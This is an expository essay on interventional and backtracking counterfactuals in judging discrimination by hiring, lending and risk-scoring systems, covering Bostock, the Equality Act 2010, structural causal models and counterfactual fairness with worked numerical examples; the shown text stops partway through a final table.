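# Backtracking and interventional counterfactuals for reasoning about protected characteristics in AI

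## Two ways to imagine that things had been different

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been true if something had been different. People use counterfactuals to judge whether a decision was unfair, including decisions made by AI systems that screen job applicants or price loans. Suppose a hiring system rejects a Black applicant. The applicant might ask, "Would I have been hired if I were white?" or "What would have had to be different for me, as I am, to be hired?" To answer the first question, we imagine that the applicant's race is different and work out whether the decision would change. To answer the second, we keep the applicant's race the same, imagine a different decision, and look for what could have led to it, such as two more years of experience or a job advert with different requirements.

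Each question suits a different method. With an interventional counterfactual, we change one thing directly and follow the consequences forward. With a backtracking counterfactual, we leave the workings of the situation unchanged and trace the difference back to different starting conditions. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same event, and philosophers have argued for decades about which one captures what people mean by "if".

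### Why the first question has legal weight

Race, sex, age and disability are protected characteristics, meaning that the law restricts treating people unequally based on them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire or refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether this covers firing someone for being gay or transgender. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read "because of" as but-for causation. Something is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. To find one, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

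Gorsuch's main example has two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and whom the employer considers otherwise identical. If the employer fires the man solely because of this attraction and keeps the woman, then changing his sex would have saved his job. Sex is therefore a but-for cause, though it need not be the only one. If two cars crash because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, both failures are but-for causes of the crash. Likewise, an employer who fires women for being Yankees fans but tolerates male Yankees fans fires those women because of sex.

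The employers replied that they would have fired a lesbian just as readily. The Court rejected this defense because Title VII protects individuals, so an employer who mistreats one man and one woman because of sex has broken the law twice. When Gorsuch changes the man's sex in his example, he keeps "attracted to men" fixed and lets "gay" change. Someone who kept "gay" fixed and let "attracted to men" change would arrive at a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired, and would find no difference in treatment. A person's sex, the sex they are attracted to and whether they are gay cannot all vary separately, because any two of them determine the third. The instruction to change "one thing at a time" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which other things stay fixed.

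Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, read the ruling as explicitly endorsing a causal notion of discrimination, one that also underlies many fairness criteria for algorithms. That seems right, though the but-for test is not the only test in American law. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 so that a worker can also win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", and the employer can then sometimes be liable even if it would have made the same decision anyway.

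In British law, the counterfactual comes from a comparison between people. Under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*, one person discriminates directly against another by treating them less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than he or she "treats or would treat others". The words "or would treat" mean that a rejected applicant doesn't have to find a real white candidate with the same record who got the job. The applicant can use an imagined one, whom lawyers call a hypothetical comparator. Section 23 adds that there must be "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two cases.

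Here too somebody has to decide what to hold fixed. If a white version of the applicant would probably have gone to a better-funded school, the comparator could be given either that school or the applicant's own. The phrase "no material difference" suggests the applicant's own, if schooling counts as material. Someone who wanted to know how race had affected the applicant's whole career would choose the better-funded one.

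In an example from the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, an employer rejects a white man's application because his name sounds African and the employer wrongly thinks he is black. This is direct race discrimination. Asking "would he have been hired if he were white?" doesn't help identify it, because he is white and was not hired. The imagined case must instead change the employer's belief about his race. So a question about the applicant's actual race is sometimes only a rough substitute for the legal question.

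### Structural causal models

To compare the two methods properly we need a way of writing down what depends on what. The standard tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations with one equation for each observed variable. Take a made-up lender who grants a loan whenever an applicant's income and savings together reach $55,000, in a town where people save a fifth of their income, plus or minus whatever luck brings them:

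- income = U₁
- savings = income ÷ 5 + U₂
- loan = yes if income + savings ≥ 55,000, otherwise no

U₁ and U₂ are exogenous variables, the unobserved inputs that come from outside the model. U₁ represents everything that determines a person's income, and U₂ represents everything other than income that affects their savings, such as an inheritance or a burst pipe. Each equation is a mechanism, which describes how a variable gets its value from its causes. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, so arrows run from income to savings and from both income and savings to the loan.

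The equations run only from right to left. Raising someone's income raises their savings, but giving them savings does not change their income, even though ordinary algebra would let us rearrange the second line to solve for income.

An applicant who earns $40,000 and has $9,000 saved must have U₂ = $1,000. The total is $49,000, so the lender refuses. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention do(income = 45,000) sets income to $45,000, and the second equation then gives savings of $10,000. The total is now exactly $55,000, so the lender approves the loan. If we had raised income but kept savings at $9,000, the total would have been $54,000 and we would have wrongly predicted a refusal. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) makes the same point about a borrower who is told that another $5,000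 of income would secure a loan. The advice predicts the decision correctly only if the adviser has counted how the extra income affects everything that depends on it.

### The firing squad

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who built much of this framework, has a grimmer example that separates the two kinds of counterfactual cleanly. In *Reasoning with cause and effect* (2011), Pearl draws a graph with a court order U, a captain C, two riflemen A and B, and a death D. The captain signals if the court gives the order. Each rifleman shoots if the captain signals. Both are good shots, so the prisoner dies if either of them fires. Writing 1 for "happens" and 0 for "does not happen":

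- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, otherwise 0

In fact the court gave the order, both men fired and the prisoner is dead. What if rifleman A had not shot?

On the interventional reading, we replace the equation A = C with A = 0 and keep the other equations the same. The court still gave the order, the captain still signaled, B still fired, and the prisoner still dies.

On the backtracking reading, we keep all four equations. Rifleman A shoots whenever the captain signals, so if he did not shoot, the captain did not signal. The captain signals whenever there is an order, so the court gave no order. Then B did not shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

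| | Order | Captain | Rifleman A | Rifleman B | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | given | signals | shoots | shoots | dies |
| A set not to shoot (intervention) | given | signals | does not shoot | shoots | dies |
| A observed not to shoot (backtracking) | not given | no signal | does not shoot | does not shoot | lives |

Which answer is better depends on why we are asking. If we want to know whether A's shot made a difference, the backtracking answer is misleading, because it implies that the man would have lived if A had held fire, when B would have killed him anyway. (The interventional answer is awkward too, because under the but-for test it means that neither rifleman caused the death. The same problem arises if an employer rejects an applicant because of both race and a missing license, and either reason would have been enough alone.) If instead we arrive later,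 see that A's rifle is cold and want to know what happened, only backtracking reasoning helps.

We can also ask how the prisoner might have survived. Intervening on D gives a bizarre story in which the court orders the execution, both marksmen fire, and the prisoner is unharmed. We learn nothing about what comes before an outcome by intervening on it. The rejected applicant's second question has the same form, because it starts from a different decision and concerns what would have led to it. Forcing the decision to "hire" leaves the application unchanged. To answer the question, we have to keep the employer's procedure fixed and look for different inputs that would have led it to "hire".

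The backtracking answer looks definite here only because the model is so small. We could add an exogenous variable for rifleman A's nerve, so that he shoots only if the captain signals and his nerve holds. The model's laws then allow two ways for him not to have shot. Either the court gave no order, in which case the prisoner lives, or the court gave the order and A lost his nerve, in which case B fires and the prisoner dies, just as under the intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise find that in a numerical model, some starting conditions reproduce the interventional answer and others do not. So a modeller who backtracks has to specify how plausible each alternative starting point is, using a probability distribution called the backtracking conditional.

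### Broken laws or a different past

An old puzzle about determinism underlies the two readings. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later. If determinism is true and something had gone differently, either the laws would not have held or the starting conditions would have been different too. This assumes that whatever follows from what would have been true would also have been true. The same dilemma arises in a structural causal model, even if physics is full of chance, because the model's equations are deterministic once we have fixed the exogenous variables.

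The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known defense of breaking the laws, first in 1973 and then at length in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). The 1979 paper begins with an example in which Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis thought that both lines of reasoning can be correct, each in its own context. In his view, counterfactuals are vague, and people usually settle the vagueness by holding the past fixed, but they may settle it differently for a while after hearing a backtracking argument. He also noticed that English speakers tend to say "would have to have been" when they backtrack.

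After distinguishing the two kinds of counterfactual, Lewis asked readers to ignore the backtracking kind. He wanted to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not. Elsewhere he had analyzed causation in terms of counterfactual dependence, so if the past depended on the present, present events might count as causes of past ones.

Lewis's account compares possible worlds by how similar they are to ours. Suppose that Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. In one possible world, everything matches actual history until just before he presses it, when a few extra neurons fire in his brain in violation of our laws of nature. Lewis called this a small miracle. Events then follow our laws, and the missiles launch. In another world, our laws are never violated, but under determinism that world must then differ from ours at every moment, however far back. Lewis counted the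 first world as closer. He gave the most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of law, then to having the longest possible stretch of exactly matching history, and then to avoiding small, local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, so a world where a second small miracle stops the signal to the rockets is not closer, even though it resembles ours more because there is no nuclear war.

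He also had a practical reason for rejecting the miracle-free world, which he took from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. If every supposition about the present altered the whole of the past, we would know far too little to work out which counterfactuals were true. This is a good objection to backtracking through the history of the universe. I think it is much weaker against backtracking in a model with six exogenous variables, because we trace changes back no further than those variables and can at least list the alternatives.

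Pearl kept Lewis's side of the dilemma without the miracles. In a 2009 passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he complained that Lewis's miracles are "elusive" and offered "principled minisurgeries" on a model's equations instead. Rather than rank whole worlds by similarity, we use the "if" clause to identify which variable to set, replace that variable's equation and solve the rest. Pearl acknowledged that the surgery blocks any inference from the supposed change back to its causes, which can be a drawback or a benefit depending on one's purpose. The surgery still breaks a law, though only a small and clearly identified one, and it requires that the variable have its own equation that we can replace without disturbing the others.

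In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Cian Dorr argues against Lewis's view. In Dorr's example, Frank has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, which is in fact true. He is debating a skeptic, and nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. If Lewis is right, a small miracle would have occurred if someone had put one there, so the law would have been false and Frank's career would have rested on a mistake. It is absurd for the truth of the law to depend on a glass of water.

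The problem is worse when Frank thinks about his own choices. After any foolish act, he can console himself that his life's work would have been wrong if he had acted otherwise, so he never has to regret anything. If he chooses by estimating how well things would go under each option, the option he already expects to take will always seem best.

Dorr prefers to let the past vary. Lewis had doubted that two deterministic worlds could stay nearly alike for long and then diverge in the right way, since small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories we can keep two histories as close as we like, for as long as we like, by starting them close enough together. The growth of small differences then helps, because it lets nearly identical pasts lead to very different outcomes. A roulette ball could have landed on any number after a history that differed only microscopically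 from the actual one. The method works less well for some events. A large comet, for example, could not have hit Washington yesterday unless it had been on a different course for weeks or perhaps years.

Dorr's argument against miracles is strong, but it gives only limited support to the backtracking in the firing squad example. On Dorr's view, if rifleman A had not fired, the distant past would have differed in some tiny physical respect that led A to lose his nerve or his trigger to jam. The court would still have given its order and the prisoner would still have died. In the model, this difference goes into A's own exogenous variable, which is the case where backtracking and intervention agree. An equation for how a company hires also differs from a law of physics, because a recruiter can ignore the scoring formula without a miracle. The absurdity of Frank's ruined career therefore does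 not carry over to every change of mechanism in a social model.

The philosopher James Woodward accepts both kinds of counterfactual. In a 2021 passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues also quote, he writes that the two "are just different, with different truth conditions". Backtracking counterfactuals suit diagnosis, where we ask how the past would have had to differ for the present to differ. To find out whether one thing causes another, we need interventional counterfactuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree, and offer their account of backtracking as a complement to Pearl's method rather than a replacement for it.

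This is consistent with experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013), in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. The rejected applicant's question "would I have been hired if I were white?" is about effects, while asking what would have had to be different is a question about causes.

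## How an interventional counterfactual about race or gender is computed

We can calculate an interventional counterfactual for a particular person in three steps. In abduction, we infer the person's exogenous variables from what we have observed about them, as we did in the earlier loan example when we worked out U₂ from the applicant's income and savings. In action, we intervene on the variable we want to change. In prediction, we solve the altered equations using the exogenous variables we inferred in the first step.

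### A hiring rule that discriminates openly

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, describe an employer who hires anyone from the majority group, but hires people from the minority only if they are qualified. Let A be 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. Let X be a qualification score that follows the standard normal distribution N(0,1), so half of all applicants score above 0. The equations are:

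- A = U_A
- X = U_X
- offer = yes if A = 1 or X > 0, otherwise no

A minority applicant scores −0.5, and the employer rejects her. Would she have received an offer if she belonged to the majority?

1. Abduction: from A = 0 and X = −0.5 we infer U_A = 0 and U_X = −0.5.
2. Action: we replace A = U_A with A = 1.
3. Prediction: X is still −0.5, but A is now 1, so she gets the offer.

If we run the same steps with do(A = 0) for a majority applicant who scored −0.5, he no longer gets an offer. Applicants who score above 0 get an offer either way.

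In this example, the observations determine the exogenous variables exactly. Often they don't, and abduction gives a probability distribution over those variables instead. Suppose a majority applicant received an offer, but his score is missing from the file. The employer makes offers to all majority applicants, so his offer provides no information about his score, and U_X keeps its original distribution. Under do(A = 0), he would have had a 50% chance of an offer.

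### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this calculation into a test for predictors. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction under do(A = a). A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected characteristic a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

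Both sides condition on x and a because both concern the same real person, whose exogenous variables we infer from those values. Only the intervention differs. On the left, we set A to the value it already has, which changes nothing. For the rejected applicant, the probability of an offer is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the hiring rule fails.

Kusner and colleagues also considered a weaker test, requiring only that the average prediction be the same under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). They rejected it because a predictor could pass even if A led it to treat half of the population much worse and the other half much better.

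The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to base decisions only on variables that A does not affect, since an intervention on A does not change them. In this model, an employer who ignored A and hired everyone with X > 0 would satisfy it, but this depends on there being no arrow from A to X.

### Changing race alone, or changing what follows from it

Bynum and colleagues ask anyone considering the "blind" rule whether the score measures only morally relevant qualifications or also different levels of access to resources. Suppose better-funded schools raise majority applicants' scores by 0.8, so that X = 0.8A + U_X, and the employer hires everyone with X > 0.

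The same minority applicant has a score of −0.5. If we change A in her application and leave everything else as it was, her score is still −0.5 and the employer still rejects her. An employer who doesn't look at A will always pass this test. If we instead use the equations to update everything that depends on A, her score becomes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and she gets the offer. The two calculations match the two possible comparators in British law, one with the applicant's own schooling and one without it.

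Counterfactual fairness uses the second calculation. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, explain why using the example of a loan applicant. Gender influences job opportunities, so the applicant's counterpart of another gender would probably have a different income. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, add that switching someone's race but keeping their zip code may produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in the real population.

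The two calculations can also disagree in the opposite direction. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of one race like red cars more, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let aggression U have mean 0 and variance 1, let half of drivers have A = 1, let taste for red cars be X = A + U, and let accidents be Y = U on some suitable scale. The insurer fits a straight-line formula to the data, either with race or without it. Consider a driver with A = 1 and U = 2, and so X = 3:

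| Insurer's formula | Actual prediction | Race changed, car taste kept | Race changed, car taste follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without race: 0.8X − 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| With race: X − A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The formula without race charges this driver for a taste in cars that comes partly from race, so it is not counterfactually fair. The formula with race is counterfactually fair because it subtracts exactly the part of X that comes from race and recovers U. If we changed race alone, we would misjudge both, because the first would look fair and the second discriminatory. Leaving out the protected characteristic can therefore make a prediction less fair, but including it does not always make the prediction fair. If race also affected accidents, perhaps because some neighborhoods had worse roads, the fitted formula would reproduce that effect and would not be counterfactually fair.

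### Predicting grades at law school

The main experiment by Kusner and colleagues uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year. The task is to predict the first-year grade from the rest. In the causal graph, race and sex each have arrows to LSAT, GPA and first-year grade.

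"Counterfactual Fairness" describes three levels of assumptions on which one can build a fair predictor. At the first level, the modeller uses only observed variables that the protected characteristics do not affect. This requires the least causal knowledge, but it leaves no variables to use in the paper's law school example, because race and sex affect both the LSAT score and the GPA.

At the second level, the modeller proposes a hidden cause. The researchers assumed that each student has some amount of "knowledge", independent of race and sex, which affects GPA, LSAT and first-year grade. They inferred the distribution of each student's knowledge from the observed data and used it to predict first-year grades.

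The third level has exact equations with additive errors, such as GPA = b + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + ε. The researchers predicted each student's GPA from race and sex alone and subtracted the prediction from the actual GPA. The difference is the residual, an estimate of ε. If a student has a GPA of 3.2 and the equation predicts 3.0 for her race and sex, her residual is 0.2. An intervention on race would change the 3.0 but not the 0.2. The researchers did the same for the LSAT and predicted first-year grades from the two residuals.

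They compared these with a "full" predictor that uses everything and an "unaware" one that leaves out race and sex. The table shows the root-mean-square error on students held back for testing, so lower is better.

| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, third level | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair, second level | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

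The fair predictors' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than the full predictor's. This modest loss of accuracy may matter less than it appears, because the researchers believe that first-year grades are themselves biased by race and sex, so some of the lost accuracy would be accuracy at predicting that bias.

To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, the researchers assumed that the second-level model was true and used it to simulate students with their actual and altered characteristics. Altering race shifted the full predictor's predictions noticeably and the unaware predictor's somewhat less. Altering sex made little difference to either, because sex had very little effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model.

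The same assumption makes the fair predictors fair and the others unfair, so this experiment cannot show that the causal model is right. The researchers accept this and say they were testing how the method performs when its assumptions hold. The problem is clearer in their second case study, which covers 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014. They proposed a hidden variable called "Criminality", independent of race, to account for searches, arrests, the use of force and the finding of weapons. They said they did not claim a solid theoretical basis for it. Despite its name, the variable could capture anything besides race that affected a stop, including an officer's mood.

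### Splitting the effect into paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids any effect of A on the prediction, however it comes about, but some effects may be acceptable. For example, in the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female than male applicants to graduate study, mainly because women applied to more competitive departments. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) that women's acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for department.

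To separate such effects, researchers often use a graph with two further groups of variables. Mediators, W, are effects of A that also affect the decision, like the choice of department. Confounders, Z, are common causes of A and the decision. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, define three effects of moving from a₀ to a₁, where Y(a₁, W(a₀)) is the decision if A were a₁ but the mediators kept the values they would have had under a₀:

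- direct effect: P(Y(a₁, W(a₀)) = y | a) − P(Y(a₀) = y | a)
- indirect effect: P(Y(a₀, W(a₁)) = y | a) − P(Y(a₀) = y | a)
- spurious effect: P(Y(a₀) = y | a₁) − P(Y(a₀) = y | a₀)

A made-up university has two departments. One admits 60% of men and the other admits 20%, and both admit women at rates ten points lower. Three quarters of men apply to the easier department, but only a quarter of women do, so the university admits 50% of men and 20% of women overall. If women applied to the departments in the same proportions as men, 40% of them would get in, compared with 50% of men, so the direct effect is −10 points. If men applied in the same proportions as women, 30% of them would get in instead of 50%, so the indirect effect is −20 points. The two effects add up to the whole gap here, but they may not when they interact.

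The spurious effect is the difference between two groups after we set A to the same value for both, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect can produce it. Rho and colleagues give the example of birthplace, which can be associated with a defendant's race because of historical segregation and can also affect a prediction of whether they will reoffend. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that spurious effects lie causally before A. Intervening on A doesn't change them, so a predictor that used birthplace could pass the counterfactual fairness test and still give the groups very different scores.

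In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) call a decision fair if it matches the one the person would have received had the protected characteristic been different along the unfair causal paths only. Their method removes the unfair part of each variable and keeps the rest. Suppose that A = 1 for men and that prejudiced managers add 2 points to men's ratings, so M = 2A + U_M. The seniority of the job someone applies for depends on gender and the rating, so L = A + M + U_L, and a company's hiring score is A + M + L. We judge that gender's effect on M and its direct effect on the score are unfair, but that its direct effect on L reflects free choice.

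A man with M = 5 and L = 8 has a score of 14. By abduction, U_M = 3 and U_L = 2. Without the prejudice, his rating M would be 3. The seniority L of the job he applied for would then be 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, because he keeps the 1 for free choice but loses the 2 that came from the inflated rating. His corrected score is 3 + 6 = 9. Under counterfactual fairness, the effect of free choice would also count as unfair, so his score would be 8.

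We can't determine mathematically which effects of race or gender are free choices. Kusner and colleagues suggest that a woman's choice of course at Berkeley could count as one, whatever cultural conditions lay behind it, but someone who thinks girls are steered away from certain subjects could reasonably disagree. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. An institution therefore has considerable freedom to defend its existing practice.

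Most of this work treats A as a category. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, extend it to continuous characteristics such as age. They use partial derivatives to measure how fast a prediction changes along each path as age rises slightly. Their fair predictor doesn't respond to age along forbidden paths and reproduces age's influence along allowed ones.

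Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on a proxy P for race or gender, such as a name, a visual feature or the languages someone speaks, rather than on race or gender itself. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′. This approach suits the earlier example of a white man whom an employer rejected because his name sounded African, since the counterfactual changes his name.

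In their linear example, the proxy also influences another feature, with X = αA + βP + U_X, and the predictor is R = λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting P = p and substituting gives p a total weight of λ₁ + λ₂β. The predictor is fair in this sense if λ₁ = −λ₂β, so that the proxy's direct effect on the prediction cancels its effect through X. This criterion is easier to interpret than counterfactual fairness, but it permits more, because the term αA remains and race can still affect the prediction by any path that avoids the proxy.

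### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires only that predictions have the same distribution in each group, P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Anyone with the predictions and group labels can check this without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are basically equivalent, which would make causal modeling largely unnecessary.

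One half of their argument is right when the exogenous variables are independent of the protected characteristic A. A counterfactually fair prediction then depends on nothing that differs between the groups, so its distribution is the same in both. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the Berkeley example without confounding. The implication doesn't automatically extend to path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which deliberately leave some differences in place.

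The other half starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and defines the hidden variable U as its output. A second predictor then returns U. Changing A doesn't change U, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that labeling a mathematical quantity U doesn't make it a cause of anything. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, gave a counterexample in which each person has two potential scores, one under do(A = 0) and one under do(A = 1), but we see only one of them. The predictor measures how many standard deviations someone's score is above or below their own group's average. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

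Whether the prediction is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the two potential scores. Suppose scores average 0 in the minority and 0.8 in the majority, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If ρ = 1, the minority applicant who scored −0.5 would have scored exactly 0.3 in the majority. Both scores are half a standard deviation below their group's average, so her prediction would not change. If ρ = 0, her majority score would have been a random draw from the majority's distribution, so her new prediction would have a 50% chance of being above average. In general, her new prediction would have mean −0.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ².

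No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody can observe the same person's score under both values of A. A predictor can therefore be counterfactually fair under one model and unfair under another, even if both models make the same predictions for all observational and experimental data. The residual method for the law school data in effect assumes ρ = 1, because it keeps each student's residual the same when race changes. Kusner and colleagues had already acknowledged that such structural equations are generally unfalsifiable and should be treated as conjectures.

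Silva is right that the criteria are different, but Rosenblatt and Witter said they were considering someone who can choose their own causal model, and their result is a useful warning about that case. If a regulator asked only for some causal model under which a lender's predictions were counterfactually fair, the lender could equalize the groups' scores and then build a model to fit. Counterfactual fairness requires more than demographic parity only if someone else can challenge the model.

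### Working with an uncertain model

Analysts rarely know the full causal graph, let alone the equations. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Bob, a local citizen whom a tax authority's system considers unlikely to have committed fraud. Income runs from 0 to 1, and the model has income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U, with N = 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob's income is 0.9, so U = 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have had an income of 0.7. If the graph had no arrow from nationality to income, his income would still have been 0.9, and the auditor would test the system with that value instead.

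With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. The researchers therefore ran an algorithm that searches for plausible graphs on 100 resampled versions of the data, and repeated the fairness audit on every graph it found. In a simulation with three variables and no background knowledge, this produced 327 graphs, counting repeats. Adding the background knowledge that A comes before the other variables reduced the count to 109, and reduced the average variance in a logistic regression's scores across the graphs from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

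Wrong restrictions could, however, produce false confidence. When the researchers forbade any arrow from A to the first feature, the variance fell further, to 0.0001, and the audit also found fewer decisions that changed with A. A narrow range means the audit is stable given the restrictions, which may be mistaken.

Even a correct graph usually leaves the answer undetermined, for the reason Silva gave, but analysts can calculate bounds. Suppose an employer hires 50% of minority applicants and would hire 80% of them if they belonged to the majority. Then at least 30% of minority applicants miss out on a job because of their group. The figure could be as high as 50% if every rejected minority applicant would have been hired as a member of the majority. So a rejected minority applicant's chance of having been hired under do(A = 1) is between 60% and 100%, and more data of the same kind won't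 narrow that range.

Rho and colleagues developed a method for estimating such bounds for any counterfactual fairness measure on categorical data. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Moving from young to old had a negative direct effect on the score, while being African-American was associated with higher scores through the spurious effect. If their model is right, that association arises from common causes of race and the score, so an audit that only intervened on race would miss it. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, calculate bounds even without a causal graph, using only the data and the ordering of variables that the counterfactual question implies. They prove that no tighter bounds are possible from that information.

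Other researchers use simpler substitutes. Ceragioli and Primiero run the classifier using only features that the protected characteristic does not affect, so a loan decision might have to ignore income and work experience. Popoola and Sheppard match each loan applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has similar finances and the same repayment outcome. They explicitly make no claim that these matches are causally valid. Matching keeps the imagined applicant realistic, but if discrimination has lowered someone's income, matching on income hides that effect.

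### What the calculations assume about A

All this work on uncertainty concerns which arrows to draw and how strong they are. The variable A itself causes trouble too. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. The proxy and matching methods avoid intervening on A, but the others take the following for granted:

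- A has at least one definite alternative value for this person, so that do(A = 1) describes a single imagined change. Critics dispute this for race.
- We can replace the mechanism that produces A without changing any other mechanism. This is the assumption of modularity.
- Variables such as schooling, income and neighborhood are either causes or effects of A, or unrelated to it, and are not part of what A is.
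- The exogenous variables we infer from someone's actual life, such as "knowledge" or "talent", would have had the same values if A had been different.

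## How a backtracking counterfactual is computed

In a backtracking counterfactual, we leave every mechanism in place, including the one that produces the protected characteristic, so we don't require modularity. But we have to decide how the exogenous variables would have differed, and the equations usually allow many answers.

### The backtracking conditional and the three steps

Von Kügelgen and colleagues settle this with the backtracking conditional, P_B(U* | U). For each actual starting condition u, it gives a probability to every imagined starting condition u*. The modeller chooses it before looking at the facts of any case. Multiplying it by the ordinary distribution of the exogenous variables gives a joint distribution over pairs of worlds, one actual and one imagined:

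P_B(U*, U) = P(U) × P_B(U* | U)

Suppose we have observed some facts z and want to know how likely Y = y* would have been if we had observed X = x* instead. There are three steps:

1. Cross-world abduction: we keep only the pairs (u*, u) in which u produces the facts z and u* produces x*, using the same equations for both. We then rescale the probabilities of these pairs so that they add up to 1.
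2. Marginalisation: for each imagined u*, we add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. This removes the actual u and leaves a distribution over U* alone.
3. Prediction: we run the unchanged equations on each u* and add up the probabilities of those that produce y*.

We can apply this to the firing squad, in the version where rifleman A shoots only if the captain signals and A's nerve holds. The exogenous variables are the court's order and A's nerve. We assume that the court gives the order in half of all cases and that A's nerve holds 90% of the time. For the backtracking conditional, we can use a rule that von Kügelgen and colleagues take from the psychologists Lucas and Kemp. With probability s, called the stability, an exogenous variable keeps its actual value, and otherwise we redraw it from its ordinary distribution.

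In fact the court gave the order and A's nerve held. With s = 0.8, the order would have been absent with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and A's nerve would have failed with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Three imagined starting conditions are compatible with A not shooting:

| Order | A's nerve | Probability before rescaling | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| not given | holds | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 | lives |
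| given | fails | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | dies |
| not given | fails | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | lives |

These add up to 0.118, so the prisoner would have died with probability 0.018 ÷ 0.118, or about 15%. Under the intervention, he dies for certain. If we think the court was much less likely to change its mind and raise only the stability of the order to 0.99, the probability of death rises to about 80%, even though the equations and facts are the same.

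### A numerical example

The main example from von Kügelgen and colleagues has three variables:

- X = U_X
- Y = X + U_Y
- Z = X + Y + U_Z

Each exogenous variable follows a standard normal distribution. For example, X could be someone's training, Y their test score and Z their pay, all in arbitrary units. Training raises pay both directly and through the score.

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would have happened if Y had been 3?

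If we intervene, we replace the second equation with Y = 3. Training stays at 1, and pay becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

If we backtrack, the second equation still holds, so X* + U_Y* must equal 3. Their actual values add up to only 2, so one or both must change. The extra point could have come from U_Y (a lucky guess, say), from more training, or from some of each:

| What changes | U_X* | U_Y* | U_Z* | X* | Y* | Z* |
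|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U_Y only | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| U_X only | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

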